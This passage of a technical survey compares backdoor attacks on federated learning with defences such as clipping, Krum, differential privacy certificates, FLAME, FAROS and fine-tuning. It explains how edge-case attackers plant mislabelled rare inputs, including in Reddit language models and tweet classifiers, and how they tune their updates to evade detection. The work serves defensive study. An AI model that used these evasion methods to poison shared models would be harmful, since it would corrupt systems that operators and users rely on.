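An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that an operator can make several copies of an input, add random noise to each, and average the model's answers. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change to the input, the change no longer matters. The operator doesn't need to know how the attacker built the model, but the size of the attacker's changes must be limited, and too much noise makes the model's answers to ordinary inputs worse. The method does little against an edge-case backdoor, because the attacker doesn't alter the input. A slightly noisy photograph of a Southwest plane still shows a Southwest plane, and the model will probably still label it "truck".

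*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the structure of the correct answers. The idea comes from random self-reducibility, which lets someone compute a function's value at one point from its values at random points. Suppose the correct function is 3x, with the arithmetic wrapping around at 101, and a backdoored model answers 7 rather than 60 when x is 20. The operator picks a random number, say 45, and queries the model at 65 (20 + 45) and at 45. The model returns 94 and 34, and the difference is 60, the correct answer for 20.

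The operator never has to query the model on the suspicious input. Each of the two queries is random on its own, so if the model is wrong on a share ε of inputs, the chance that at least one of the two outputs is wrong is at most 2ε. This bound holds regardless of who trained the model, whether the attacker tampered with data or updates, and whether the backdoored input is natural. The operator needs only the model's outputs, not its weights.

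The method works only if the correct function has a suitable structure. Christiano and colleagues report that Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have efficient procedures for functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial, and can produce a whole clean model for another class of functions. Nobody has found such a structure in the labels of ordinary photographs. For example, adding a random picture to a photograph of a plane gives an image of nothing in particular, and its label doesn't help identify what the original showed.

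## Whether limits on update size keep these backdoors out

An operator who can't rely on finding a backdoor in the finished model has more reason to prevent one during training. Sun and colleagues found that clipping client updates prevented a backdoor on ordinary handwritten 7s, but Wang and colleagues found that it failed to prevent backdoors on planes, digits and tweets that were missing from honest clients' data. Both results can be right, because clipping limits how far a client can move the model in one round, and a patient attacker can spread the necessary change over many rounds.

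### How far a clipped client can move the model

Wang and colleagues set the clipping bound at 2 for the plane and digit tests and at 1.5 for the tweet tests. With a bound of 2 and ten equally weighted clients, one malicious client can move the shared model by at most 2/10 = 0.2 in a round. The malicious client in these tests took part every tenth round for 500 rounds, or 50 times. If its updates all point in the same direction and nothing reverses the changes, it can move the model by up to 50 × 0.2 = 10.

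The limit of 0.2 assumes that all clients have equal weight. In federated averaging, a client's weight depends on how many examples it reports, and the server can't check the number. A client that claimed to hold half of all the examples in the round could move the model by 1, so a server that relies on clipping also has to cap the weights.

Under the assumptions of Theorem 1, a backdoor for the 784 plane photographs lies within 28ε/ρ of the current model. If ε were 0.1 and ρ were 1, that distance would be 2.8, which an attacker could cover in 14 appearances but not in one round. If ρ were 0.1 instead, the distance could be as large as 28, and 50 appearances might not be enough. Wang and colleagues don't report ε or ρ for the networks they attacked, and their plane classifier is too narrow for the theorem to apply anyway.

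The theorem also leaves out what honest clients do between attacks. In the two-parameter airplane-or-truck model, the attacker has to push w₂ below −2. With a bound of 2 and a tenth of the weight, each appearance lowers w₂ by 0.2. Suppose that honest training then removes a share r of the accumulated error before the attacker returns. The error stops growing when the honest clients remove as much as the attacker adds, which happens at

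0.2 / r

If r is 5 percent, the error can approach 4, and the attack succeeds. If r is 20 percent, the error can't exceed 1, however long training lasts.

| Error removed between attacks | Appearances needed with a bound of 2 | Appearances needed with a bound of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 21 |
| 2% | 12 | 26 |
| 5% | 14 | Never succeeds |
| 20% | Never succeeds | Never succeeds |

Halving the limit on update size defeats the attacker if honest clients correct enough of the backdoor, but only delays the attacker if they correct almost none of it. An attacker who chooses rare inputs is trying to keep that correction as small as possible.

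A tight enough bound would make even a slow attack impractical, but it would also restrict honest clients. The model can still learn patterns that many clients share, because their updates add up. Nine honest clients who agree can move the model by 1.8 in a round, while a client who is the only one with some kind of data can move it by only 0.2, the same as the attacker. Because clipping limits the length of an update regardless of its direction, a bound that lets one person with unusual data gradually teach the model something true will usually let an attacker teach it a comparable error.

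Shrinking the average update doesn't change this balance much. Dao and colleagues varied the server learning rate, the factor that multiplies the average update before the server adds it to the model. At a low rate, a backdoor with a fixed trigger formed more slowly, but it also faded more slowly once the attack stopped. The toy model does the same, since a lower rate reduces both the attacker's step and the honest correction. Dao and colleagues recommend a middle setting, between 0.4 and 0.6.

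### Clipping, Krum and the geometric median

Wang and colleagues tested clipping and three forms of robust aggregation against the plane, digit and tweet backdoors, with one attacker participating every ten rounds. Unlike clipping, the three aggregation rules require access to individual updates.

Krum measures how far each update lies from the others and keeps only the one closest to its neighbours. Multi-Krum averages several of the updates closest to their neighbours, for example nine out of ten if the server expects at most one attacker. The third rule uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Outliers affect it less than they affect the average. For example, if each update is a single number and nine clients send 0 while one sends 10, the average is 1 but the median is 0.

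The results depended on how much of the client's device the attacker controlled.

| Rule | Attacker changes only the data | Attacker also limits its own update |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Gets through, but more slowly | Gets through |
| Geometric median | Gets through, but more slowly | Gets through |
| Krum | Stopped | Gets through |
| Multi-Krum | Stopped on planes, gets through on tweets | Gets through |

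Training on mislabelled planes tends to produce a long update. Krum and Multi-Krum rejected such updates because they were too far from the others. Clipping shortened them but still accepted them, and Wang and colleagues explain that the attacker could then insert the backdoor a part at a time. On the tweets, the malicious updates were close enough to the others for Multi-Krum to accept them, but Krum, which is stricter, rejected them.

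An attacker's update can pass for an ordinary client's under all four rules if the attacker keeps it short. Krum may then help the attacker, because it replaces the average with the single update it selects. With ten equally weighted clients, a malicious update of length 1 moves the model by 0.1 under averaging, but by 1 if Krum selects it and discards the other nine.

The researchers achieved these successes after carefully tuning the attacker's limit to the defence. A limit that worked against clipping was too loose for the other rules in the plane experiments. A real attacker might not know which rule the server uses. The experiments show that a well-informed attacker can get past each rule, and that is enough to refute a claim of security. They don't show how often a less informed attacker would succeed.

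A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of the paper asked about another rule, the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, in which the server drops the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. The researchers then tested it on the planes, trimming 10 percent, and found it more robust than Krum or the geometric median. The attack needed about 1,500 rounds, roughly three times as many as before, to reach a backdoor accuracy of 35 percent, or about 69 of the 196 test pictures.

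In the toy model, this rule would stop the attack. The nine honest clients return w₂ unchanged, so the attacker's value is the lowest and the server always drops it. In a real network, honest clients' values for each parameter vary, and the attacker's value will often fall within their range. That probably explains why the trimmed mean slowed the attack without stopping it.

In Wang and colleagues' test on the planes, weak differential privacy did defend against the backdoor when enough noise was added, although they write in the paper's introduction that their attacks are robust to defences based on differential privacy. They object that this much noise also made the model less accurate, most of all on correctly labelled Southwest planes.

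### Why the two experiments disagree

Both groups tried to make a model classify some EMNIST 7s as 1s, with 30 clients in each round, so comparing their digit experiments is the best way to find out why they disagree.

| | Sun and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs attacked | Ordinary 7s by 30 chosen writers | 7s from Swedish church records |
| Correct copies among honest clients | Yes | No |
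| Clipping bound | 3 | 2 |
| Attacker takes part | Every round | Every tenth round |
| Furthest the attacker can move the model in 100 rounds | 100 × 3/30 = 10 | 10 × 2/30 = 0.67 |
| Result | Clipping largely stopped the attack | The attack got through |

If the server weighted all clients equally, Sun and colleagues' attacker, which failed, was allowed to move the model 15 times as far as Wang and colleagues' attacker, which succeeded. But Wang and colleagues' attacker had 166 digits, while honest clients had about 101 on average. If the server weighted clients by their numbers of examples, that attacker could move the model by about 1.1 in 100 rounds, about a ninth of what Sun and colleagues allowed.

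The size of the permitted change therefore can't explain the results. Neither can the training method, since Sun and colleagues also used projected gradient descent to keep the malicious model close to the shared one, and then scaled the change up to the bound. Wang and colleagues credit Sun's team with suggesting projection, but Sun's team had already run a version of it.

The main difference is how well the honest clients' data covers the target. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the targeted writers could be honest clients themselves, and nearly everyone else had similar 7s with the right label, so r in the toy model was large. Backdoor accuracy would then level off early, and more rounds would not have helped the attacker. With the church records, r was small, so the error could build up over 500 rounds. Wang and colleagues also started from a partly trained model, so honest updates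 were probably short and disturbed the backdoor less.

The two groups also chose their bounds differently. Sun and colleagues compared bounds of 3, 5 and 10 and found that the tightest one reduced accuracy almost not at all. Wang and colleagues tuned their defences on the digits so that main-task accuracy still reached about 90 percent within 500 rounds. They found that a stricter bound also lowered backdoor accuracy, but made the model worse at its main task and sometimes kept training from converging. They don't dispute that a tight enough bound stops the attack, but argue that it would harm training too much for an operator to use.

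That last claim is less certain than the rest. Lycklama and colleagues used bounds below 1 on handwritten digits without slowing training, although they were defending ordinary 7s in a different set-up. Neither group reports a direct test, which would attack the same rare digits under the same bound, with and without correctly labelled copies among the honest clients. Wang and colleagues combined such copies with a defence only on the planes, using Krum, Multi-Krum and weak differential privacy.

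### Tests on photographs, posts and tweets

Naseri and colleagues tested clipping on more kinds of data than Sun and colleagues did. Besides digits, they used CIFAR-10 photographs, posts by 51,548 Reddit users and tweets from 660,120 accounts. Each run lasted 300 rounds, with one attacker in every round. The table gives backdoor accuracy, separately for each of the three Reddit sentences.

| Data | Attacker's aim | No defence | Clipping | Clipping and a little noise | Full differential privacy |
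|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Classify red cars as cats | 90% | 26% | 14% | 8% |
| Reddit | Complete three sentences about London | 83%, 78%, 81% | 62%, 60%, 70% | 57%, 55%, 60% | 40%, 39%, 50% |
| Sentiment140 | Judge tweets with "I feel great" as negative | 95% | 43% | 35% | 15% |

Clipping alone did not noticeably reduce main-task accuracy on any of these datasets, but full differential privacy lowered it from 84 to 78 percent on the photographs, from about 20 to 16 percent on Reddit, and from 80 to 55 percent on the tweets. The Reddit figures are low even without privacy because predicting the next word is hard for any model. The tweet task has only two possible answers, so 55 percent is little better than guessing.

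None of these tests used inputs chosen for being rare. The digit backdoor responded to an artificial white pixel, and "I feel great" is an everyday phrase that the attacker inserted into tweets. Red cars are natural inputs, and the researchers gave the attacker the images of them, but red is a common car colour and the honest clients had plenty of other cars. The Reddit backdoors come closest to an edge case. They end a particular sentence with a word the attacker chose, as in "people in London are aggressive", much as Wang and colleagues did with Athens.

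Clipping was least effective on those sentences, as one would expect if it depends on honest clients to correct the error. But the attacker could also change the model more on Reddit. With about ten clients in a round and a bound of 10, it could move the model by about 1 each round, compared with 0.125 on the digits, where there were 24 clients and a bound of 3. The Reddit network is also much larger, so moving it the same distance may not have the same effect. These results show that clipping works against several common backdoors, but the experiments didn't include the case where Wang and colleagues say it fails.

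### What full differential privacy guarantees

Full differential privacy offers something that no experiment with a particular attack can, a limit that holds for every attack and every input. The definition compares training with and without one client. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, extend it to k malicious clients with a standard result called group privacy. Adding the clients one at a time multiplies the probability by e^ε and adds δ at each step, which gives

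P(A with the k clients) ≤ e^(kε) × P(A without them) + δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

Here A can be any set of final models, including the set of all models that label a certain Southwest plane "truck". The formula doesn't contain the probability of the input, so the guarantee is the same for a rare photograph as for a common one. It also holds however the attackers train and however well they cooperate, as long as the server clips the updates, adds the noise and accounts for every round in ε.

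Suppose that without attackers, one training run in a hundred would produce a model that makes this mistake. If we leave out the small δ term, the guarantee gives these limits.

| ε | Malicious clients k | Factor e^(kε) | Highest probability of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.11 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1.65 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 5 | 148 | No limit |
| 1 | 10 | 22,026 | No limit |

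At ε = 0.1, five attackers can hardly change anything. At ε = 1, ten attackers could make the mistake certain without violating the guarantee. Even if the starting probability were one in a million, the bound in the second case would be about 15 percent, with 2.2 percentage points from the first term and, at δ = 0.00001, about 13 from the second.

The starting probability is a particular problem for edge cases, because a model trained on few examples of something is more likely to get it wrong even without an attack. If honest training mislabelled the plane in 30 percent of runs, five attackers at ε = 0.1 could raise that to 49 percent, which is much weaker protection than before even though the factor is the same.

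Xie and colleagues turn the guarantee into a certificate for individual predictions. Let F_A be the model's confidence in its preferred label, averaged over many training runs, and F_B its average confidence in the runner-up. If δ is negligible, the preferred label stays the same for any number of attackers below

K = ln(F_A / F_B) / (2ε)

An ordinary plane might have average confidences of F_A = 0.95 and F_B = 0.02, and a rare one 0.5 and 0.3. At ε = 0.1, K is 19.3 for the ordinary plane and 2.6 for the rare one, so the certificate covers 19 attackers for the first but only two for the second. At ε = 1, it covers one attacker for the ordinary plane and none for the rare one. An operator can't just keep lowering ε, because the extra noise makes the model less confident and brings F_A and F_B closer together.

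In their experiments, this trade-off allowed predictions to be certified against only a few attackers. They trained models with 200 clients to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and estimated the average confidences from 1,000 trained models. The best setting was an ε of about 0.63, which kept accuracy at 97 percent and certified some predictions against about four malicious clients, or 2 percent of the total. The number of malicious clients tolerated fell when clients' data differed more. Since the certificate applies to the average prediction, an operator who releases one model gets only the limit on probabilities.

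The guarantee also depends on the number of attackers rather than their share of the population. If attackers controlled 1 percent of ten million phones, keeping the factor at 1.65 would require an ε of 0.000005. Full differential privacy is more promising against one or two dishonest participants than against malware on a small percentage of phones.

Differential privacy can reduce backdoor accuracy even when its formal guarantee is too weak to rule out an attack. Naseri and colleagues made ten of 100 clients malicious in a digit experiment with ε = 3, which gave kε = 30. At that value the guarantee sets no useful limit, yet backdoor accuracy fell from 67 to 20 percent. Main-task accuracy also fell, from 98 to 82 percent. Like the clipping results, these figures cover only the attack tested, in this case the white-pixel attack, and a better attack could succeed more often.

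Noise is a less reliable defence when the clients add it themselves, as they do in some systems to protect individual training examples from the server. A malicious client can leave the noise out, and Naseri and colleagues found that backdoors then became more effective than when no client added noise. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, found that malicious clients can also coordinate false noise that hides their individual updates but cancels in the sum. Their attack reached an average backdoor accuracy of 90.3 percent against six defences, in tests that included an edge-case backdoor on tweets.

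## What later defences achieve against rare-input backdoors

An update's length is a poor guide to whether it is malicious, so since 2020 researchers have examined other properties. Some defences compare the directions of updates, test returned models on unusual inputs or examine what happens inside the network. Others try to clean the combined model instead, and Fenaux, Wang and colleagues propose in *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) that a server should do both. A few of these methods have reduced the success rate of edge-case backdoors to a few percent, but results vary widely between tests, and Fenaux and colleagues tested no natural rare inputs.

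### Thirteen defences under the same conditions

BackFed, a benchmark by Dao and colleagues, makes the widest comparison. It repeats its undefended edge-case runs with each of 13 defences, with 10 percent of the clients malicious. Each round used 10 of 100 clients for the planes (ResNet-18) and 30 of 3,550 for the handwriting (LeNet). Every run began with a period of honest training so that the defence could stabilise. The table covers nine of the 13 defences and shows average backdoor accuracy over the last 30 rounds of the attack, and main-task accuracy from separate runs without an attack.

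| Defence | Backdoor, planes | Backdoor, handwriting | Main task, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 91.6% | 74.8% |
| Norm clipping | 46.8% | 93.8% | 73.3% |
| Krum | 32.5% | 96.5% | 68.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 35.4% | – | 72.5% |
| FoolsGold | 14.5% | 95.0% | 10.2% |
| Robust learning rate | 2.8% | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| FLAME | 58.0% | – | 72.6% |
| DeepSight | 49.7% | – | 73.7% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 24.4% | – | 61.3% |
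| FLDetector | 41.9% | – | 74.1% |

The main-task figures appear in an appendix section named after the handwriting dataset, FEMNIST, but they fit CIFAR-10 better. The network had reached 74 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 before the attack, and FoolsGold's 10.2 percent is about what guessing would give on CIFAR-10's ten classes, whereas FEMNIST has 62. The paper's false-alarm rates for rounds without attackers come from the same section and probably also belong to CIFAR-10. For the defences marked with a dash, Dao and colleagues report how many attackers each caught on the handwriting task, but not the resulting backdoor accuracy. The other four defences did no better on the planes than no defence.

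The two lowest figures for the planes are misleading because both defences badly damaged the network. Under the robust learning rate, the server checks whether enough clients' updates move a parameter in the same direction, and if they don't, it moves the parameter the opposite way. In the two-parameter airplane-or-truck model, only the attacker changes w₂, so the server would undo the attack. But updates from honest clients with different data also conflict on many parameters, and a network trained this way classified only 27.9 percent of ordinary pictures correctly. Its backdoor accuracy on the planes also reached 100 percent at some point in the run, which suggests instability more than protection. FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another, left the network no better than guessing.

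Dao and colleagues call Multi-Krum the best detector and write that it reduced the edge-case attack to below 20 percent, but the figure they report is 35.4 percent. They also told the server how many updates in each round were malicious, which a real server wouldn't know.

### Direction and clustering

In FLAME, published in 2022, the server measures the angle between each pair of updates, keeps a majority that point in similar directions and discards the rest. It then shortens any remaining update that is longer than the median, averages the remaining updates and adds noise.

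On the planes, FLAME rejected only 7 percent of the malicious updates. Of the updates it rejected in rounds with an attacker, 2.6 percent were malicious. Those rounds averaged about 1.5 attackers among ten clients, so if the server had rejected updates at random, about 15 percent of them would have been malicious. The malicious updates must have looked more typical than many honest ones. In rounds without attackers, FLAME rejected 39.3 percent of the honest updates. Discarding honest updates gives the remaining malicious ones more weight, which probably explains why the backdoor did better with FLAME than without it.

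According to Fenaux and colleagues, a newer method, AlignIns (2025), checks the direction of each update in two ways. The server compares the whole update with the shared model, then checks whether the signs of the update's largest entries match the signs that most clients sent. If most clients raise a parameter and one client lowers it, that counts against the client. The server discards the outliers and clips the rest. BackFed does not include AlignIns, so there is no comparable figure for it on rare inputs.

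Better results come from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FAROS*, who exaggerate the differences between updates before comparing them. After normalising the updates, the server replaces each entry g with

sign(g) × |g|^φ

where φ is at least 1. Take two updates, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The cosine of the angle between them is 0.96, so they look almost alike. With φ = 2 they become (0.64, 0.36) and (0.36, 0.64), and the cosine falls to 0.85. The server chooses a high φ when all the updates are similar, since a stealthy attacker might be hiding among them, and a φ close to 1 when they already differ a lot. It then finds a core of clients whose updates agree best, averages that core, and keeps only the clients closest to the average. The final step combines those clients' original updates, without the exaggeration.

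The test used 200 clients, with 20 taking part in each round, and the version of the edge-case attack in which the attacker also limits its own update. It used VGG-9 for CIFAR-10 and LeNet-5 for digits. Scope is an earlier defence that uses a fixed φ.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: main task | CIFAR-10: backdoor | Digits: main task | Digits: backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 63.7% | 99.1% | 88.4% |
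| Multi-Krum | 85.9% | 56.7% | 97.4% | 30.0% |
| Weak differential privacy | 72.1% | 15.8% | 98.7% | 85.0% |
| Scope | 85.1% | 5.1% | 98.4% | 16.1% |
| FAROS | 85.9% | 2.7% | 98.8% | 3.8% |

These are the best edge-case results of any defence here that keeps the main task nearly intact, but there are some reasons to doubt them. The paper's text gives 4.67 and 5.78 percent for FAROS, while its table gives 2.67 and 3.78. For Scope on the digits, the text gives 6.12 percent and the table 16.12. If the text is right, FAROS hardly improves on Scope. Hu and colleagues also don't state what share of the clients was malicious, only that most were honest. They took the attack's settings from the Scope paper, so the attacker had not adapted to FAROS. That makes it a fairly mild test, since Wang and colleagues had needed careful tuning to get past the older defences.

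### A detector trained on simulated attacks

The server can also use a detector trained to recognise malicious updates. *Sibai* (Götz, Krauß and Dmitrienko, 2025) trains its detector on simulated federations, each with 11 honest and nine malicious models. The detector first compresses each model's parameters and appends the model's distances from the shared model. Two identical copies of a network then each turn one model of a pair into a list of 512 numbers, and a small second network uses the distance between the lists to predict whether one of the models is malicious.

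The *Supplementary Material for Sibai* includes tests on Southwest planes labelled "truck", with nine of 20 clients malicious. The detector caught every malicious model and rejected no honest ones, and main-task accuracy didn't change. However, the detector's training set included this attack as one of its five kinds. The result therefore shows that a server can detect an attack covered in training, which is easier than detecting one that uses an airline, costume or film director the defender didn't anticipate.

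Backdoor accuracy in these tests was between 8.7 and 18.9 percent, even though no malicious update got through. The reason given is that an honest model also mistakes some of these planes for trucks, because unusual planes are hard to classify. In one series of tests, backdoor accuracy stayed at 18.87 percent as the attacker tried harder to resemble an honest client, as one would expect if the figure came from the honest clients alone.

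A backdoor accuracy of 15 percent can therefore mean that the attack failed completely, or that it partly succeeded, since FAROS reached 2.7 percent with a different set-up. Edge-case results need a baseline from the same network trained without attackers. The baseline matters less for a fixed trigger, because a small white square rarely causes the attacker's intended error by accident.

### Behaviour on probe images

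BackdoorIndicator (2024) is well suited to detecting backdoors on rare inputs. Before sending out the shared model, the server trains it to give chosen labels to some images unrelated to the main task. Ordinary training on a client's device should undo this. Training on mislabelled unusual images tends to preserve it, because the model is still being trained to give odd labels to odd inputs. The server tests each returned model on the unrelated images and rejects those that still give too many of the chosen labels. The server doesn't need to know which inputs the attacker has chosen.

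In the BackFed test on planes, BackdoorIndicator rejected 99.2 percent of the malicious updates. But only 13.6 percent of the updates it rejected were malicious, a slightly lower share than if it had rejected every update. In rounds without attackers, it rejected 99.1 percent of the honest updates. The shared model could therefore hardly learn anything, which explains the fall in main-task accuracy to 61.3 percent and probably much of the fall in backdoor accuracy too.

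On handwriting, the defence caught fewer attackers (32.4 percent), but its rejections were more accurate. About a quarter of them were correct, compared with a tenth for random choice. The probe images therefore carry some information about edge-case attacks, but in these tests not enough for a server to rely on. A less strict threshold might have worked better on the planes.

### What happens inside the network

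Two updates of similar length and direction may still affect a network's internal activations differently. DeepSight (2022) inspects the returned models for signs of a backdoor before clustering them. In BackFed's tests, it detected only 7.7 percent of attackers on the plane task but 56.7 percent on the handwriting task, the best result there among six detectors. Only 38 percent of the updates it rejected on the handwriting task were malicious, so it discarded more honest updates than malicious ones.

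*RBBD*, by Poudel, Upadhyay and Upadhya, proposes a method of this kind specifically for edge cases. The server holds 5,000 clean images and uses the model's internal activations on them to find the rarest 5 percent, those whose activations lie far from the usual clusters. It adds each client's update to a copy of the shared model and passes the images through it. One score measures how much the activations have moved overall. A second measures whether the answers have changed more on the rare images than on the common ones, which would be suspicious because honest training should affect both. The server combines the scores, reduces the weight of suspicious clients and temporarily excludes any it has flagged in three consecutive rounds.

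The experiment used an artificial trigger, a white square of 3 by 3 pixels on pictures of planes. The reported backdoor accuracy of 3.1 percent was therefore not measured on natural rare inputs. Any operator would also have noticed the attack, because without a defence the network classified only 6.2 percent of clean pictures correctly, which is worse than guessing among ten classes.

The method also needs the right rare images. In the airplane-or-truck model, an attack changes only w₂, the weight for one airline's colours. If none of the server's images has those colours, their scores don't change and the client looks honest. A real network doesn't separate features so neatly, so a rare plane may resemble the server's other rare images enough for the attack to change some of their scores. A test on Southwest planes would have to measure that change.

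### Discarding part of every update

A server, or clients working without one, could also apply the same filter to everyone's updates without deciding who is malicious. *TASER* (Huang and Yang, 2026) does this for swarms of drones that train a model by exchanging updates with their neighbours.

Each drone splits its update into frequencies with the discrete cosine transform. For an update of two numbers, (3, 1), the transform gives their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. Dropping the difference and reversing the transform gives (2, 2), which preserves the average but not the difference between the numbers. An update with millions of numbers has millions of frequencies. The drone scores each frequency by how strongly and consistently it appears in training on its own data, then requests only the highest-scoring ones, for example the top 10 percent, from its neighbours.

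Huang and Yang report backdoor accuracy below 20 percent under the edge-case attack when 20 percent of 200 clients are malicious. Main-task accuracy fell by about 5 percent on CIFAR-10 with VGG-9 and hardly at all on handwritten characters with LeNet. But they write that the malicious clients used "a fixed trigger pattern", which an edge-case attack doesn't have, so it isn't clear which inputs they tested. Backdoor accuracy below 20 percent could mean that the attack failed or that it still works on some planes, depending on how often a network trained only by honest clients makes the same error.

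The theory behind the filter is also less convincing for rare inputs. Huang and Yang observed that backdoors were concentrated in the middle frequencies, but in an attack that optimises an artificial trigger. The frequencies also depend on the order in which the program lists the network's parameters. Reordering the units in a layer changes the frequencies but not the network's answers, so a backdoor has no obvious reason to stay in one band.

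### Certified training

The defences described so far have been tested only in experiments, but CRFL (2021) aims to prove robustness to backdoors. After each round, the server limits the length of the whole shared model's parameter vector, not just that of the updates, and adds random noise to it. When someone uses the model, the answer is the majority vote of many noisy copies.

The noise limits the effect of a small change to the model. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction and an attacker has moved the parameters by a total distance of σ. Then no answer can gain or lose more than 38 percentage points of the expected vote. An ordinary plane that would have received 95 percent of the votes still receives at least 57 percent, so it is still classified as a plane. A rare plane that starts with 70 percent could fall to 32 percent, so the guarantee does not rule out a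 misclassification. More noise reduces the effect of the attacker's change, but it also lowers the starting vote. As with certificates from differential privacy, the inputs an edge-case attacker would choose are likely to have the weakest protection.

Poudel and colleagues list strong assumptions and a significant loss of accuracy among CRFL's drawbacks. Dao and colleagues describe CRFL but publish no edge-case result for it. CRFL has the practical advantage over most other defences that it can be used with secure aggregation, because the server works on the combined model and doesn't need to see individual updates. Removing a backdoor by fine-tuning has the same advantage.

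### Hammer and Anvil

Fenaux and colleagues try to explain why so many defences fail. They describe a backdoor attack by its deviation, the distance between the average update expected from honest clients and the average expected from malicious ones:

δ = ‖E[average honest update] − E[average malicious update]‖

They divide defences into two types. The "anvil" consists of outlier detection and robust aggregation, and it works better the larger δ is, because an update far from the others is easier to spot or limit. The "hammer" consists of methods that remove a backdoor afterwards, usually by training the shared model a little further on clean data. It works better the smaller δ is, because a weakly planted backdoor takes less training to erase. With clean data f, a training procedure T and a number γ between 0 and 1, they write this step as

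w_new = (1 − γ)w + γT(w, f)

Suppose the anvil stops every attack with a deviation above δ₁, and the hammer removes every backdoor with a deviation below δ₂. If δ₁ is 3 and δ₂ is 2, an attack with a deviation of 2.5 survives both. If better fine-tuning raises δ₂ to 4, the two ranges overlap and no attack survives both. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pair of defences covers every deviation in this way.

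The hammer is an adapted form of super-fine-tuning, a known method that alternates high and low learning rates. The high rates often ruined federated models, so the adapted version limits the size of each training step. The server needs a small clean dataset, which might come from a trusted client, volunteers or public sources. Most tests used 2,000 images, which is 4 percent of the training data and less than a single client has.

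They tested the theory with 20 clients, a ResNet-18 network and CIFAR-10. Their attacker knows the defence and sees all the honest updates in a round before shaping its own. They designed attacks on 13 defences and say that breaking each one takes at most four malicious clients. They ran the attacks on seven, including their own fine-tuning method used alone. For the other six, including AlignIns, they argue that the attacks should work because similar defences failed. On MNIST digits, however, breaking FLAME took eight malicious clients.

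The table shows how many malicious clients the attacker needed on CIFAR-10 with and without fine-tuning. The accuracy figures are for the combined defence.

| Anvil | Clients needed, alone | Clients needed, with fine-tuning | Backdoor accuracy | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
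| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |

The highest number tested was eight. Multi-Metrics is a detector that combines three distance measures. Median-of-means averages the updates within random groups and takes the median of those averages. The first three combinations also held on MNIST and when clients' data differed.

"Undefeated" here means that backdoor accuracy stayed below 50 percent. The highest figure for an undefeated combination was 37.9 percent, in the test with uneven data. An attacker who wanted a car to misread a sign might be satisfied with one failure in three. The defence also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. With eight attackers present, the undefended network got about 85 percent of these pictures right, five to ten points more than the three successful combinations.

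Even so, the improvement is large. Krum alone failed against a single attacker, with a backdoor accuracy of 97.3 percent, but adding fine-tuning kept backdoor accuracy to 26.9 percent against eight attackers. The three combinations in the table that succeeded all reject suspicious updates outright, while the two that failed only limit their effect. The theory puts both kinds in one group and states that every anvil removes any backdoor above some deviation. Clipping is a counterexample, because it still adds a shortened version of the update to the model, however long the original was.

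### Fine-tuning without the rare inputs

Fenaux and colleagues mention backdoors on natural features, such as green cars, but report no experiment with rare natural inputs. They argue that a defence which withstands an attacker with full information will also withstand weaker attackers. This argument covers attackers who know less, but not attackers who choose different inputs. The choice of inputs matters a great deal for the hammer.

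Defences that fine-tune on clean data assume that these data come from the same distribution as ordinary users' data. If Southwest planes make up one in 10,000 of users' pictures, a random sample of 2,000 has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one. CIFAR-10 contains none. In the airplane-or-truck model, fine-tuning on data without these planes never changes w₂, so a backdoor survives whether w₂ is −2.1 or −10. For this input, δ₂ is effectively zero, and the attacker can choose any deviation that gets past the anvil.

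Fine-tuning on ordinary planes could still weaken the backdoor in ways the toy model leaves out. It could raise w₁, the weight for wings, enough to outweigh the error on the airline's colours. In a real network the two features also share many parameters, and the high learning rates disturb all of them. Results on artificial triggers give some reason for optimism, since a backdoor can evidently fade without a correctly labelled example of the exact input. Fine-tuning removed a trigger backdoor that one client in 20 had planted without adapting to the defence, even though the clean data contained no pictures with the trigger.

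Edge-case backdoors on rare handwriting seem to fade more slowly than backdoors with a fixed trigger. In BackFed, they lasted about four times as long once the attack stopped. Ordinary training is gentler than super-fine-tuning, so this doesn't show how well super-fine-tuning would remove them. But it is a reason not to assume that results for triggers also hold for rare inputs.

An operator could make fine-tuning more likely to weaken a backdoor by collecting unusual examples instead of sampling at random. Wang and colleagues found that their backdoors weakened when honest clients trained on correctly labelled rare inputs, and the same examples should help in a fine-tuning set. The operator would have to guess which rare inputs to include, which is easier for images of airlines' planes than for the many possible sentences about a city.

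### How edge-case attacks compare with newer ones

Since 2020, other researchers have developed triggers that the attacker optimises against the current shared model. Dao and colleagues tested two of these, A3FL and IBA, alongside the older attacks. The table shows backdoor accuracy with no defence and with Krum.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, Krum | Handwriting, no defence | Handwriting, Krum |
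|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | 58.2% | 5.1% | 65.2% | 0.2% |
| Trigger divided among attackers | 37.8% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Edge case | 46.6% | 32.5% | 91.6% | 96.5% |
| A3FL | 96.9% | 31.9% | 60.1% | 3.4% |
| IBA | 100% | 100% | 97.6% | 100% |

Without a defence, the edge-case attack is the fourth strongest of five attacks on CIFAR-10 and the second strongest on handwriting. With Krum, it ranks second on both. It loses less strength than most of the attacks when the server uses a defence. Multi-Krum's results on handwriting support this. Even when given the number of attackers, Multi-Krum identified only 2.1 percent of the malicious updates from the edge-case attack, compared with 26.3 percent of those from the fixed trigger.

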